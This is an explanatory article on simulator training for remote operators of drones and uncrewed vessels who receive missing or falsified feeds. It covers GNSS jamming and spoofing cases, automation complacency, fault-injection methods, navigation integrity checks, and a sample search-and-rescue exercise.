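# Simulator training for operators who receive false or conflicting information from autonomous vehicles

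## What remote operators see and how it goes wrong

In simulator training, remote operators practice supervising drones, ground robots and uncrewed ships whose reports may be missing, wrong or in conflict. These machines, called autonomous platforms, carry out part of their task without moment-to-moment human control. The operator may be far away and learns about the platform's situation almost entirely from the data it transmits. When the data stop or are wrong, the operator has to work out what is happening and decide whether to step in. A simulator lets operators experience these failures often without risking a real vehicle. It also lets an instructor compare a trainee's conclusions with the ground truth, the actual state of the simulated world, which the trainee cannot see.

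The remote operator's work is called supervisory control. The operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes while the machine steers. Radio delay makes this hard to avoid. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA Ames chapter on human factors, Hobbs reports that a command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft through a nearby ground antenna, and that a round trip by satellite takes a second or more. Even delays shorter than 100 milliseconds can spoil manual tracking, so an aircraft that needed constant stick inputs would be hard to fly by satellite and could not survive an interruption in the link. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore carry some automation. They have also crashed more often than crewed ones. In 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9 drones at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes the gap partly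 to hardware without backups and partly to designers who neglected the operator.

### The operator's station

NASA's research station for small drones is a fair example of what a remote operator sees. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes a map with an icon for the vehicle, next to a column of panels for vehicle status and numerical readings. Two more panels cover onboard automated systems, one that steers the drone around other aircraft and forbidden areas and one that picks a landing site in an emergency. NASA built the station to study how one person might manage several vehicles, although each operator controlled only one in its first two usability studies.

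Each stream of information on such a screen is a feed, and each comes from a different source. The map position comes from the platform's navigation computer, which typically combines data from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, with data from onboard sensors such as an altimeter and accelerometers. Video comes from a camera, often with what Hobbs calls a "soda straw" field of view. Status messages come from the onboard software. Target labels come from a classifier, a program that marks objects in the video as, for example, a person or a vehicle. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes work to give infantry squads this kind of target recognition from small drones. Alerts usually come last, because software produces them by applying rules to the other feeds.

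| Feed | What the operator sees when it is missing | What the operator sees when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Map position | A frozen or vanished icon, often with a warning | An icon moving smoothly along the wrong track |
| Camera video | A black, frozen or "snowy" picture | An old picture that passes for a live one |
| Status messages | No updates | A normal message about something that did not happen |
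| Target labels | An unmarked object, just as if nothing were there | A confident label on the wrong object |
| Alerts | A quiet screen, just as if all were well | An alarm without a cause |

Operators can usually tell when information is missing in the cases in the upper rows of the table, but not in those in the lower two. There, they see the same empty picture whether the classifier has missed a vehicle or there is no vehicle to find.

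Several feeds can also share one source. The map icon, the distance to the next waypoint and the alarm for leaving a permitted area may all derive from the same position estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, they will all be wrong and still agree with each other. A useful cross-check compares feeds from different sources, for instance the map position with a landmark in the video.

### When information goes missing

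A dead sensor or a broken cable can remove a single feed, but jamming, which drowns a satellite or radio signal in noise so that the receiver degrades or loses it, can remove several. Military and police units now jam often enough, largely as a defence against drones, that Britain's aviation regulator has issued guidance on the side effects. According to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026), jamming can cut a drone's video, block or corrupt the commands sent to it, and disable both its automatic return home and its geofence, the software boundary that keeps it inside a permitted area. Large military trials have affected GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles away. The loss of the return function matters most to an operator, who would otherwise rely on it when everything else has failed. Moving-map applications may also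 keep displaying a position during jamming even though it is inaccurate.

Hobbs describes what happens when the control link is interrupted. The aircraft first continues with the last command it received. An onboard timer then starts a pre-programmed procedure, perhaps a climb to regain the signal or a flight to a chosen point. When the link returns, the pilot regains control, but inputs made during the gap could jolt the aircraft. The operator sees at once that the link is lost, but has to know what the aircraft will do while nobody can watch it.

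Hobbs quotes remote pilots who had trouble with lost-link procedures. One crew did not update the procedure after the start of a flight, and if the link had failed later on, the aircraft would have flown into terrain on its way to the next waypoint. The link held, and the next crew caught the error at handover. Another pilot's aircraft kept burning fuel by turning for home at every brief outage, so the pilot set the timer that delays the turn to run for almost the whole mission. In many systems the pilot's voice calls to air traffic control also travel through the aircraft, so a lost link cuts those off too. When this happened to one crew, they found that nobody had the controllers' telephone number.

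### When information is false

Delay produces the mildest kind of false information, readings that were accurate when taken but are out of date when the operator sees them. A pilot in Hobbs's chapter could not tell that the aircraft had a stuck throttle until it was 300 feet above the altitude where it should have levelled off. The pilot could not hear the engine or feel the aircraft's attitude change, and some lag in the readings was normal.

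Platforms can also give a misleading account of their own actions, sometimes only by omission. Politowicz and colleagues note that on some vehicles the collision-avoidance software cannot send its data to the ground. Operators then see the drone change course and have to guess why. A status message can also be wrong because the software reports what it was commanded to do, or relies on a false position to conclude that the vehicle has arrived. Classifiers add errors that no fault light will indicate, since a model that performs poorly still draws detection boxes on the screen. BAE Systems' *What they never told you about autonomy* (2026) acknowledges that a recognition model trained on unrealistic sensor data may perform poorly in operations.

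In spoofing, an attacker deliberately feeds a receiver counterfeit satellite signals so that it reports a false position or time. The receiver may not raise an alarm. EASA (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists the usual signs: navigation positions that disagree, an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed, shifts in the clock, and spurious terrain warnings. These are signs seen in airliners, whose crews have independent instruments and a window, while the operator of a small drone may have neither.

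Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* cites figures from the airline association IATA showing 67% more jamming incidents in 2025 than in 2023 and 193% more spoofing incidents. At sea, RCR Wireless' *GPS jamming attacks threaten critical sectors* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Windward counted more than 1,100 ships with GPS interference on one day in March. Some were plotted at airports and some inside a nuclear power plant. Those positions are obviously wrong, but a false position is harder to spot when it is a few hundred metres from the true one and moves at a believable speed.

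### The Texas demonstration

The best-documented example of that harder case is a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team took over a small, unmodified uncrewed helicopter representative of those police use. The aircraft was hovering on autopilot about 60 feet above the ground, and the transmitter was on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

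The spoofer produced counterfeit GPS signals that matched the genuine ones at the helicopter's antenna to within a few metres, so the receiver registered no jump when the slightly stronger counterfeits displaced the real signals. The team then gradually shifted the false signals to indicate that the helicopter was rising. The autopilot corrected for the false climb, and the helicopter dropped. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control.

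The helicopter measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS. But its navigation software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter, and the false speed was enough to make the height estimate wrong even though the altimeter was working. Because an autopilot works to hold the estimated position at the commanded point, the ground display in such an attack could show a fairly steady hover while the aircraft was moving.

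Todd Humphreys, who led the team, later warned against expecting too much from comparing GPS with other onboard sensors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, he explains that motion sensors drift and that engineers use GPS to estimate the drift. An attacker who moves the false position more slowly than the sensors normally drift can therefore pass the check.

A magazine passage reproduced in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Aviation Week and Space Technology* (2012) describes the helicopter falling with "its operator unaware control has been hijacked". But the people at White Sands had arranged the attack, so the test provides no evidence about how soon an unwarned operator would have noticed, although it is strong evidence about a receiver and an autopilot.

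Much of the interest in the test came from an event six months earlier, in December 2011, when Iran obtained a US stealth drone, an RQ-170, largely intact. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reported an unnamed engineer's claim that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain why the drone was so intact.

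American specialists interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran could have found a stealth aircraft, jammed its encrypted military GPS signal at high altitude and replaced it with one the aircraft would accept. Shepard and colleagues also call the claims "highly questionable", but mention a conjecture that the drone might have fallen back on unencrypted civilian signals once the military ones were jammed. Iran's claim that it spoofed the drone remains unproven. The Texas team established only that the technique works on a civilian drone at short range.

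### Why people notice late

Even a visible discrepancy helps only if the operator is looking at it. Researchers say operators should have calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator might skip a stretch of video because the classifier marked nothing in it. The terms overlap in practice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists both failures to act and wrong actions among the results of complacency.

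They also separate complacency from trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency concerns where people direct their attention, so a busy person may neglect a system they do not much trust. In the experiments they review, complacency was greatest when the automation was consistently reliable and people had other tasks to do at the same time. When people had only one task, reliability did not affect complacency. Eye tracking showed that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen, and moving that display to the centre did not fix the problem. Looking away from a machine that is nearly always right may even be rational. These findings are discouraging for an operator watching four drones, who has both reliable automation and competing tasks.

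An operator who notices a failure must take over, and people often do a task worse after leaving it to a machine for a while. The usual explanation is that they have lost track of the situation and must rebuild their picture of it before they can act. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 university students on simulated air traffic control. Over three half-hour sessions, the students had to prevent 30 conflicts between aircraft, with help from automation that failed on six of them. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and the student decided what to do. An indicator showed that the automation was active, even when it failed.

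Both groups caught about the same share of the missed conflicts, but the students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict; the equivalent figure for fatigue was 1.40. Students did better, however, when their trust in the automation was above their own average. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this trust was calibrated rather than complacent, reflecting a better sense of when the automation would err. But an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down.

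The participants were students handling aircraft on a radar-like map, and the experiment did not compare short and long monitoring periods. It supports a modest conclusion for drone supervisors: the more the machine does, the longer the operator is likely to take to recover from a failure, and a tired or overloaded operator is more likely to miss the failure entirely.

### Training people and training machines

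A synthetic training environment is a simulated world, with simulated vehicles and sensors, in which people practise tasks. (The US Army also uses the phrase as a programme name.) Much the same software can train or test a vehicle's AI, and companies often sell it for both people and AI. BAE Systems writes that it uses its OdySSEy environment both to rehearse missions and to generate training data for military AI models. NextGenDefense's *Counter-drone simulation* describes a use that involves no human trainees, in which Duality AI uses simulated scenes to develop a system for the XM30, the US Army's next infantry vehicle.

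Simulation for training an AI model must supply large amounts of realistic sensor data. A human trainee can manage with cruder pictures, but needs a station that fails the way the real one does and an instructor who can explain afterwards what happened. A vendor's evidence that simulation has improved a classifier therefore does not show that it improves the judgement of the person reading the labels.

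The most visible training of people is military. Defense One (2025) reports that a US Army battalion built its own drone simulator to keep soldiers in practice between large exercises. Its commander called the simulator "essentially" a video game. The live exercises are now demanding. Army Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) describes one in Lithuania that involved nearly 1,000 personnel and included drone swarms and jamming.

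Hobbs and Null's *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* lists police, firefighters and disaster-response services among the civilian users of remotely piloted aircraft. These services face the same feeds with smaller budgets. In the United States, a proposed rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight has been under White House review since July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The rule would set knowledge and training requirements for the "flight coordinators" who oversee the aircraft, but would not require them to hold a remote pilot's certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*.

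Operators who supervise ships from shore need comparable practice with charts, radar and video. Naval simulators already come close to the real workplace. BAE Systems says its maritime simulation environment can run operational software on the same terminals that operators use at sea. For airlines, EASA recommends including jamming and spoofing scenarios in crew training. This is one reason much of what researchers know about false navigation data comes from pilots aboard the aircraft.

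## How a simulator corrupts the information it shows

Armed forces can practise under real jamming, but the signal reaches well beyond the training area. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) describes the trouble this causes in the United States, where the authorities normally announce GPS tests to pilots in advance. Lisa Dyer, the alliance's director, said that a federal safety database nonetheless lists unannounced tests, as well as announced ones that disrupted so many cockpit systems that airline pilots hoped controllers would have them stopped. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into a ridge in New Mexico's Capitan Mountains, killing all four people on board, while the military was running high-powered GPS-denial exercises at nearby White Sands Missile Range. The pilot had reported jamming to controllers. Investigators have not yet determined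 the cause of the crash.

A simulator can remove or falsify a vehicle's position without transmitting anything. It does this by keeping a true version of the world, in which the vehicles move, and a corrupted version for the trainee's screen.

### From ground truth to the screen

The simulator first computes the ground truth, including each vehicle's position, speed, heading and what is beneath it. A sensor model then turns this into what a working sensor would measure. A GNSS receiver would give a latitude, longitude and height with an error of a metre or two, and a camera would give an image of the scene from the lens's position. A fault model then alters or withholds this measurement. Finally, the result passes through the vehicle's navigation software and a simulated radio link to the operator's display.

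For a sensor that produces numbers, the first three steps fit into one line:

z = h(x) + b + v

Here x is the true state of the vehicle, including its position, speed and heading. The function h picks out the part that the sensor measures, so h(x) is the reading a perfect sensor would give. The term b is the injected error, which is zero until the instructor starts a fault. The term v is ordinary noise, a small random error that changes with every reading. The sum, z, is the measurement that the rest of the simulated vehicle receives. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same equation to describe GPS spoofing of a drone, with the attacker's signal in place of b.

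Suppose a drone is 2,000 m east of its launch point, the noise is 1 m and the instructor has injected a 50 m error. The navigation software receives 2,051 m. It would receive the same number if the drone had flown 50 m farther east and there were no fault, so only a second source of information can distinguish the two cases.

Some faults do not fit the sum as well. A frozen sensor repeats an old z, a delayed sensor delivers each z late, and a sensor that drops out delivers nothing. A target label is a word, so the simulator replaces it with another word, usually with a set probability for each kind of mistake. For example, it might label a tractor as a truck in 5% of frames.

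| Fault | What the simulator does | Cue for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Sends no reading | A blank panel, or a "last updated" time that stops advancing |
| Frozen value | Repeats the last reading | A number without its usual flicker, although the vehicle is moving |
| Constant bias | Adds a fixed b | A jump at the start, then the same offset from every landmark |
| Slow drift | Lets b grow from zero | No jump, only a growing mismatch with feeds from other sources |
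| Added noise | Makes v larger | A jittering icon and restless numbers |
| Delay | Delivers each reading late | A vehicle that seems slow to obey, and feeds out of step with each other |
| Replay | Plays back an earlier stretch of data | A lively, plausible feed that ignores new commands |
| Wrong label | Swaps one category for another | A label that does not fit the picture, or changes from frame to frame |

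A vehicle's activity can hide signs that its information is corrupted. A frozen position reading looks normal while a drone hovers, and replayed video of an empty road looks much like live video. A commanded turn exposes both because the feed should change but doesn't. A bias present from the start of the exercise produces no sudden jump in the readings to alert the operator.

Instructors can get some of these faults ready-made from PX4, open-source autopilot software that can run entirely in simulation. Its *failure injection* page lists sensor faults including "off", "stuck", "slow", "delayed" and "intermittent", as well as "garbage", which is random noise, and "wrong", which means invalid values that still look reasonable. According to a newer version of the page, in one type of simulation "stuck" stops a motor's rotor while its speed controller keeps reporting zero revolutions, and "wrong"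 stops the motor without anything reporting it. The drone loses a motor either way, but only with "stuck" does the operator receive a reading that shows why it is falling.

### A drift of two metres a second

Slow drift leaves the faintest cue in the table. Suppose a trainee supervises a simulated drone that is following a straight road north with its camera pointing down. The instructor makes the GNSS reading slide east by 2 metres every second. After t seconds the injected error is b = 2t metres, or 600 metres after five minutes.

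The autopilot treats the false eastward movement as real and steers west to cancel it. If it does this perfectly, the map icon stays on the road while the drone drifts west, ending up 600 m away after five minutes. The simulator draws the camera video from the drone's true position. From a height of 100 m, a lens with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 115 m wide, so the road leaves the picture after roughly half a minute. From then on, the video shows a field while the map still shows the drone above the road. Over open sea, the video would not reveal the error.

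The trainee gets a different problem if the simulator adds the error only to the map and the autopilot still steers by the correct position. The drone and its video stay on the road while the icon drifts 600 m to the east. The map and the video disagree by the same distance as before, but trainees learn to look for a drifting icon, whereas an autopilot that has accepted a false position tends to keep the icon on the planned route.

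The Texas researchers who spoofed the helicopter at White Sands also spoofed a yacht. According to the university's Cockrell School of Engineering, the crew corrected the course each time the navigation system reported a discrepancy, and each correction took the yacht slightly off its true line. The electronic chart showed a straight course while the wake curved. The yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one. Todd Humphreys recalled that everyone aboard could feel the turn. An operator on shore would not have felt it, and would have needed a camera facing aft to see the wake.

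### Why the alarm may not sound

Navigation software usually tests a reading before relying on it. It predicts the next GNSS reading from its last estimate and the vehicle's motion. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, r. Noise alone makes the residual vary, so the software squares it, divides by the expected variance, s², and raises an alarm if r²/s² exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a chi-squared test because r²/s² follows a chi-squared distribution when noise is the only cause of the residual.

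If s is 3 m and the threshold is 25, the alarm sounds when the residual passes 15 m. It would sound at once if the instructor moved the reported position by 600 m in one step, but probably not with the 2-metre drift. If a reading arrives every second and the software moves its estimate halfway towards each one, every prediction starts from a position that has already absorbed most of the earlier error. The residual settles at around 4 m, which makes r²/s² about 1.8, and it stays there while the total error climbs to 600 m. Real navigation software also estimates speed and acceleration, which changes the figures, but it has the same weakness because the test still compares new false readings with an estimate that old false readings have already shifted.

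A cumulative test adds up successive squared residuals, giving older ones less weight. Wan and colleagues set its threshold so that the alarm sounds when the weighted average exceeds the limit for a single reading. This keeps one noisy reading from causing an alarm, but a steady residual below the limit still passes. Because an average fluctuates less than a single reading, a designer could lower the limit to catch slower drifts without many more false alarms, though a sufficiently slow drift would still pass.

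Detecting GPS spoofing does not restore the drone's correct position. In the design that Wan and colleagues propose, the drone stops using GPS after an alarm and relies on motion sensors, whose error accumulates without limit. The drone then tries to leave the spoofer's range within the "escape time", which they define as the period during which the position error should remain tolerable.

The simulated vehicle therefore needs the same checks as the real one, with the same thresholds. If the checks are missing, a sudden jump will produce no alarm and trainees will learn that the system never warns them. Checks that are too sensitive will teach trainees to wait for a warning that may not come in the field. The simulation must also continue realistically after an alarm, with the vehicle's position becoming less certain over time.

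### One fault, many displays

A false position affects more than the map. EASA lists clock shifts and false terrain warnings, and NBAA, the American business aviation association, says spoofed signals may also change the indicated ground speed and altitude. On newer aircraft, the passengers' moving map also uses GPS. *Suspected Spoofing*, guidance from the avionics maker Garmin, adds unexpected autopilot commands, or oscillations in straight and level flight.

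A simulator has to reproduce that whole pattern. When the drone's GNSS position drifts, every reading and alarm derived from it must follow the false position, and the "waypoint reached" message must appear when the false position reaches the waypoint. The compass heading, airspeed and camera picture should stay correct. However, any coordinates printed over the video come from the drone's estimate of its own position and will be wrong by about the same 600 m. If the operator marks a stranded hiker in the video, the marker will land in the wrong place on the map.

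A list of sensors is not enough to work out these dependencies. The White Sands helicopter had a working altimeter, for example, but its height estimate still depended partly on GPS. The simplest solution is usually to inject the fault at the sensor and let the vehicle's own software, or a faithful copy of it, pass the error on to the displays. Each display is then right or wrong for the same reason as in the real vehicle. A fault in the display itself, such as a frozen video window, should be injected at the display.

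Editing a simulator's displays one by one makes it easy to miss some. In one spoofing experiment with student pilots, for example, the researchers could not falsify the simulator's map, so it stayed accurate when a real spoofer might have corrupted it. Trainees on such equipment can become good at finding cues that do not exist in the field. Instructors call this negative training, which means practice that teaches a habit harmful in real work.

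*GPS Spoofing on UAV Simulation using Ardupilot* (Li and Song, 2025) shows how easily a simulation can accidentally reveal an attack. In their software-only simulation, false coordinates pulled a drone off a straight line and into a circle. Just before the drone turned, the console displayed a notice that a remote message had arrived. Trainees would soon learn to watch for that notice, which a real spoofer would not send. Li and Song wanted to study attacks rather than train anyone, and they acknowledge that their simulation had only a two-dimensional map, with no wind or obstacles. It therefore offered no view of the ground to compare with the map.

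Exercise staff can also reveal faults that trainees should detect themselves. In large US Army staff exercises, they often introduced GPS problems with "white cards", scripted prompts telling the players that something had happened. Dupre, Paschal and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Operations in a Contested Space Domain*, accept that the cards made players work through a problem, but warn that a card may alert players to trouble they should be learning to recognise on their own. The cards also took several people a lot of time to plan and deliver, which limited how many an exercise could include.

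### Linking a jamming model to a battle simulation

The Army wanted its simulations to produce these effects automatically. The Air Force already did this in its Blue Flag exercises with a tool called the GPS Environment Generator. Dupre and colleagues describe how the generator calculated how much accuracy a GPS-guided weapon lost near an enemy jammer. Another simulation then worked out how far from the target the weapon would explode, and the players saw the reduced damage in their mission report, without anyone handing them a card.

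Hasan, Mendoza and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Navigation Effects into Synthetic Environments for Improved Cyberspace Training*, connected the same generator to an Army battle simulation. Their prototype has three main parts. OneSAF simulates the battle, moving soldiers and vehicles and resolving their fire. GIANT, the navigation model behind the generator, simulates satellites, receivers, antennas, motion sensors and jammers. CyberBOSS passes messages between them and gives the exercise staff a control screen. The data go round in a loop:

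1. OneSAF sends out the true position of each simulated unit.
2. GIANT works out which signals would reach the unit's receiver, allowing for terrain and jammers, and calculates the resulting position error.
3. The generator sends the size of that error, horizontal and vertical, to a server within CyberBOSS.
4. The server picks a "perceived location" at random around the true one, using a bell-shaped distribution whose width depends on the error.
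5. OneSAF stores the perceived location in the unit's simulated GPS receiver and uses it when the unit navigates or calls for artillery fire.

OneSAF keeps a unit's true position throughout, so the unit can be in one place and act as if it were in another. In Hasan and colleagues' example, the control screen shows exercise staff the unit's icon at its true location and a shaded copy 716 m away, with an arrow between them. The arrow's direction is arbitrary, and a circle through the shaded icon indicates that the perceived location could be anywhere on it. An instructor can see how far off the perceived location is, but would also want to know the direction of the error when discussing the exercise afterwards.

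Hasan and colleagues ran one scenario with the jammer off and on. With it off, the perceived position of a simulated forward observer, the soldier who directs artillery, was within 1 or 2 metres of its true position, and the artillery hit its target. With the jammer on, the perceived position was badly wrong, so the observer passed on the wrong target location and the shells landed too far away to do harm. The runs show that an error calculated in one simulation can change the outcome in another. This is useful engineering, but both the observer and the gunners were software, no trainee took part, and nobody measured learning.

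The prototype also covered only jamming, although the paper presents the approach as suitable for spoofing too. A random position around the truth is a reasonable stand-in for a receiver affected by noise, because it is equivalent to a larger v in the formula. Simulating spoofing requires a b that moves smoothly in a chosen direction, which a fresh random draw at each update cannot produce. Even for jamming, independent draws hundreds of metres apart would make an icon jump around the map, while a real navigation system would smooth out some of the movement. These jumps would matter a great deal if a trainee were watching the icon for signs of interference, but they matter little when a unit's position is used only to decide where shells land.

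Hasan and colleagues planned to extend the system to soldiers in live exercises, so that simulated jamming would appear on their real equipment.

### Hardware between the antenna and the receiver

Halldale's *Train Against GNSS Jamming Without Transmitting Anything* describes PARALLAX, a Force Effect device launched in November 2026 that sits between a platform's own GNSS antenna and receiver. The device mixes simulated jamming or spoofing with the real satellite signal inside the cable, so nothing goes out over the air.

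Before an exercise, staff place imaginary jammers on a map and set each one's strength, signal type and active times. Each device calculates the signal its platform would receive from every jammer, given the terrain. As the platform moves, its navigation gets worse, drops out or leads it off course. Staff can control all the devices from one workstation and connect them to a wider exercise system. Force Effect says the device works with any GNSS receiver on any platform, without integration work. All of these capabilities are the maker's claims, and Halldale reports no trial with operators.

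If the device works as described, it solves much of the consistency problem, because the receiver, navigation software, alarms and displays are all real. The false signal should affect them in training as it would in the field, including in ways that a simulator's designers would have overlooked. But the device corrupts only the receiver it is connected to. A nearby tablet or second vehicle with its own antenna would still show the correct position unless it had a device too. In an exercise meant to represent wide-area jamming, trainees might discover that they can always trust the tablet.

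Other people's navigation is no longer at risk, but the vehicle still is, because it can hit something while moving with a false position. For an uncrewed aircraft, the exercise staff would need an independent way to track it and someone ready to take over, like the safety pilot at White Sands.

### False sensor data for a real drone

Pant, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University reduced that danger by flying a real drone indoors (*MIXED-SENSE*, 2024). The hall covered 20,000 square feet and had a 30-foot ceiling, and 60 motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's movements. A computer copied those movements to a digital twin in a simulated outdoor scene, such as a city street. The simulator calculated what a GNSS receiver would measure at the twin's position, including errors from signals bouncing off buildings, and sent the result to the real drone by wifi. The drone therefore navigated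 by a simulated outdoor position while flying with its real motors, battery and aerodynamics.

Timing was one of the main difficulties. The tracking, simulation and wifi together took about 27 milliseconds, but the drone's PX4 autopilot corrects for a delay of about 100 milliseconds, which is typical of a GNSS receiver. Without the missing 73 milliseconds, that correction would have caused an error of about 0.7 metres at 10 metres a second, so Pant and colleagues delayed each reading by that amount. This method works only when the simulation is faster than the sensor it imitates. An operator's video or map in a training simulator also needs a realistic delay, because a feed that arrives faster than the real one hides a delay that the operator has to learn to handle.

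The team then simulated a replay attack, in which the receiver picks up satellite signals that were recorded elsewhere and rebroadcast. The drone left its planned path and crashed. Its autopilot runs a chi-squared test on the residuals, but the test did not trigger the failsafe because the researchers had designed the false signal to keep the residuals below the threshold. The result confirms the arithmetic of slow drift on a real aircraft, although the demonstration used only one type of drone and a set-up that favoured the attack.

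In a second part of the demonstration, four cameras around the hall tracked the drone independently. Software detected the attack by comparing their measurements with the drone's own, and the drone then used the cameras' measurements to correct its path. The cameras helped because they did not depend on GNSS. An operator who compares the map with a landmark in the video makes the same check more slowly.

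Pant and colleagues built MIXED-SENSE to test drones and their defences, and no operators took part. It could still be useful in training because an operator at a normal control station would see a real aircraft respond to a false position, with the wobbles and lags that simulated aircraft tend to lack. But few training units have a hall with 60 tracking cameras, and an indoor drone cannot drift 600 m.

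### Errors that nobody injected

Simulators also show false positions that no instructor added. Some exercises include real ships and aircraft by using the position reports they broadcast. The reports arrive at intervals, and the simulator fills the gaps by dead reckoning, projecting the last known movement forward. The simplest version is P = P₀ + V₀Δt, where P₀ is the last reported position, V₀ the velocity at that moment and Δt the time since. McRobie (2025) points out in *Mission Possible*, a paper from the defence company Thales, that the error grows with Δt, or with Δt² in versions that include acceleration.

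A ship moving at 10 metres a second might turn 90 degrees to starboard just after a report. One minute later, the simulator shows it 600 m straight ahead of the reported position, while the ship is actually 600 m to the right of that position, so the icon is about 850 m from the ship's true position. When the next report arrives, the icon jumps to the new position, which McRobie calls teleportation. Projected ships can also cross land, because the formula does not include the coastline.

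These errors look like spoofing to a trainee who is learning to detect false data. Garmin lists sudden, unexplained changes of position among the warning signs of spoofing, and real interference has made ships appear to be at airports. A trainee who reports that a ship jumped has observed it correctly, but an instructor who knows only about the planned faults may mark the report as a false alarm. If such jumps are common, trainees may start to ignore them. Linked simulators project the positions of each other's vehicles in the same way between updates, so two team members can briefly see the same drone in different places.

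McRobie proposes replacing the formula with an AI model that would steer each ship plausibly between reports, avoiding land and reacting to events in the exercise. A separate program would look for suspicious data in the incoming reports. Prototyping had begun when the paper appeared, but the paper gives no test results. McRobie acknowledges that a ship that behaves more realistically may end up further from the real ship's position. That may be acceptable in most exercises, but in training about unreliable feeds, a convincing invented track could hide the gap in the data that the operator is supposed to notice. With either method, instructors need a record of which positions the simulator received, which it projected and which they falsified themselves, or they will not be able to tell a trainee's mistake from a simulator error.

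## How a training exercise is built around a failure

Trainees who fly simulated drones as they like may never meet a false position, or may meet one when it makes no difference. Oser, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, in *Establishing a Learning Environment for JSIMS*, reject this kind of free play for most training because it leaves practice and feedback to chance. They were writing about a US military simulation system for task forces that can exceed a thousand people, but the method they recommend also suits one operator at one screen. They call it the event-based approach to training. The designer works in this order:

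1. Choose the skill, such as noticing that a drone is not where the map shows it.
2. Plan "trigger events" that call for the skill, usually several of differing difficulty, spread over the exercise.
3. Write down which responses to each event will count as correct.
4. Build a scenario that contains the events, and test it.
5. Run the exercise and record what the trainee does at each event.
6. Debrief the trainee from that record, then keep it for comparison with later trainees.

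The scenario comes fourth because its purpose is to deliver the events. Trainees should not notice that the events are planted, or they may stop behaving as they would at work. Trainees must also be free to make their own decisions, so the exercise staff need a way to deliver each event no matter what a trainee does.

Oser and colleagues report that the approach improved performance among aircrews, warship combat teams and teams from several services, though at least one of them was an author of every study they cite for this. *Developing an unmanned aerial system training* (Keebler, Dietz and colleagues, 2013) later showed how to write scenarios and measures of this kind for drone operators, but it was a proposal, not a trial.

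### A search with three drones

In this invented example, the trainee practises recognising a false position before it misdirects a search. A walker is missing in a moorland valley, and the trainee supervises drones A, B and C as they search neighbouring sectors. Each drone flies north–south lanes on autopilot, 100 m above the ground. Its camera points straight down and covers a strip about 115 m wide. The trainee watches the video, marks anything of interest and radios the coordinates to a coordinator, played by the instructor, who directs a rescue team on foot.

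Such an exercise can run on an inexpensive simulator. *Collaborative Development of a Synthetic Task Environment by Academia and Military* (Rebensky, Carroll and colleagues) describes a search-and-rescue simulator for a single small drone. The drone flies an automatic search pattern while the operator moves the camera and takes pictures. A small team, including four high-school interns, built the simulator with a commercial game engine in less than nine weeks.

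| Time (min:sec) | What happens | What the trainee can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The search begins | Three correct positions and three matching videos |
| 8:00 | A rock face blocks some of drone C's satellites for 20 seconds | A "position accuracy low" warning, while C's video still matches the map |
| 12:00 | The coordinator asks for a look at a shed | Drone B's camera tilts towards the shed, then returns to straight down |
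| 14:00 | B's GNSS reading starts to slide east at 0.5 metres a second | No jump and no alarm |
| 16:00 | The coordinator asks for battery estimates and a new search area for C | Extra work, just as B's error reaches 60 m |
| 17:00 | B's error reaches 90 m | The map shows B above a footbridge, but the video shows a stream with no bridge |
| 20:00 | B's error reaches 180 m | B's video shows a parked tractor that A photographed earlier, with coordinates 180 m east of A's |
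| 22:00 | B's error reaches 240 m | A red jacket appears in B's video, with coordinates 240 m too far east |
| 26:00 | The exercise ends | |

B's icon stays on its lane while the autopilot steers the drone west to correct for the false drift. After about two minutes, landmarks on the centre of the lane have moved out of view. The coordinator's request at 16:00 distracts the trainee at about that time.

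B's camera-angle reading, which does not depend on GNSS, shows the camera pointing straight down. This is evidence against a plausible innocent explanation for the missing footbridge, that the camera did not return properly after tilting at 12:00. From a height of 100 m, the camera would have to be tilted by about 42 degrees to centre the picture 90 m to one side.

Operators can also compare the positions that drones A and B give for the tractor. These are 180 m apart, so either one of the drones is wrong or somebody has moved the tractor. Both videos show the tractor beside the same barn, so it hasn't moved. The barn's position on the map matches A's coordinates, so B is reporting the false position.

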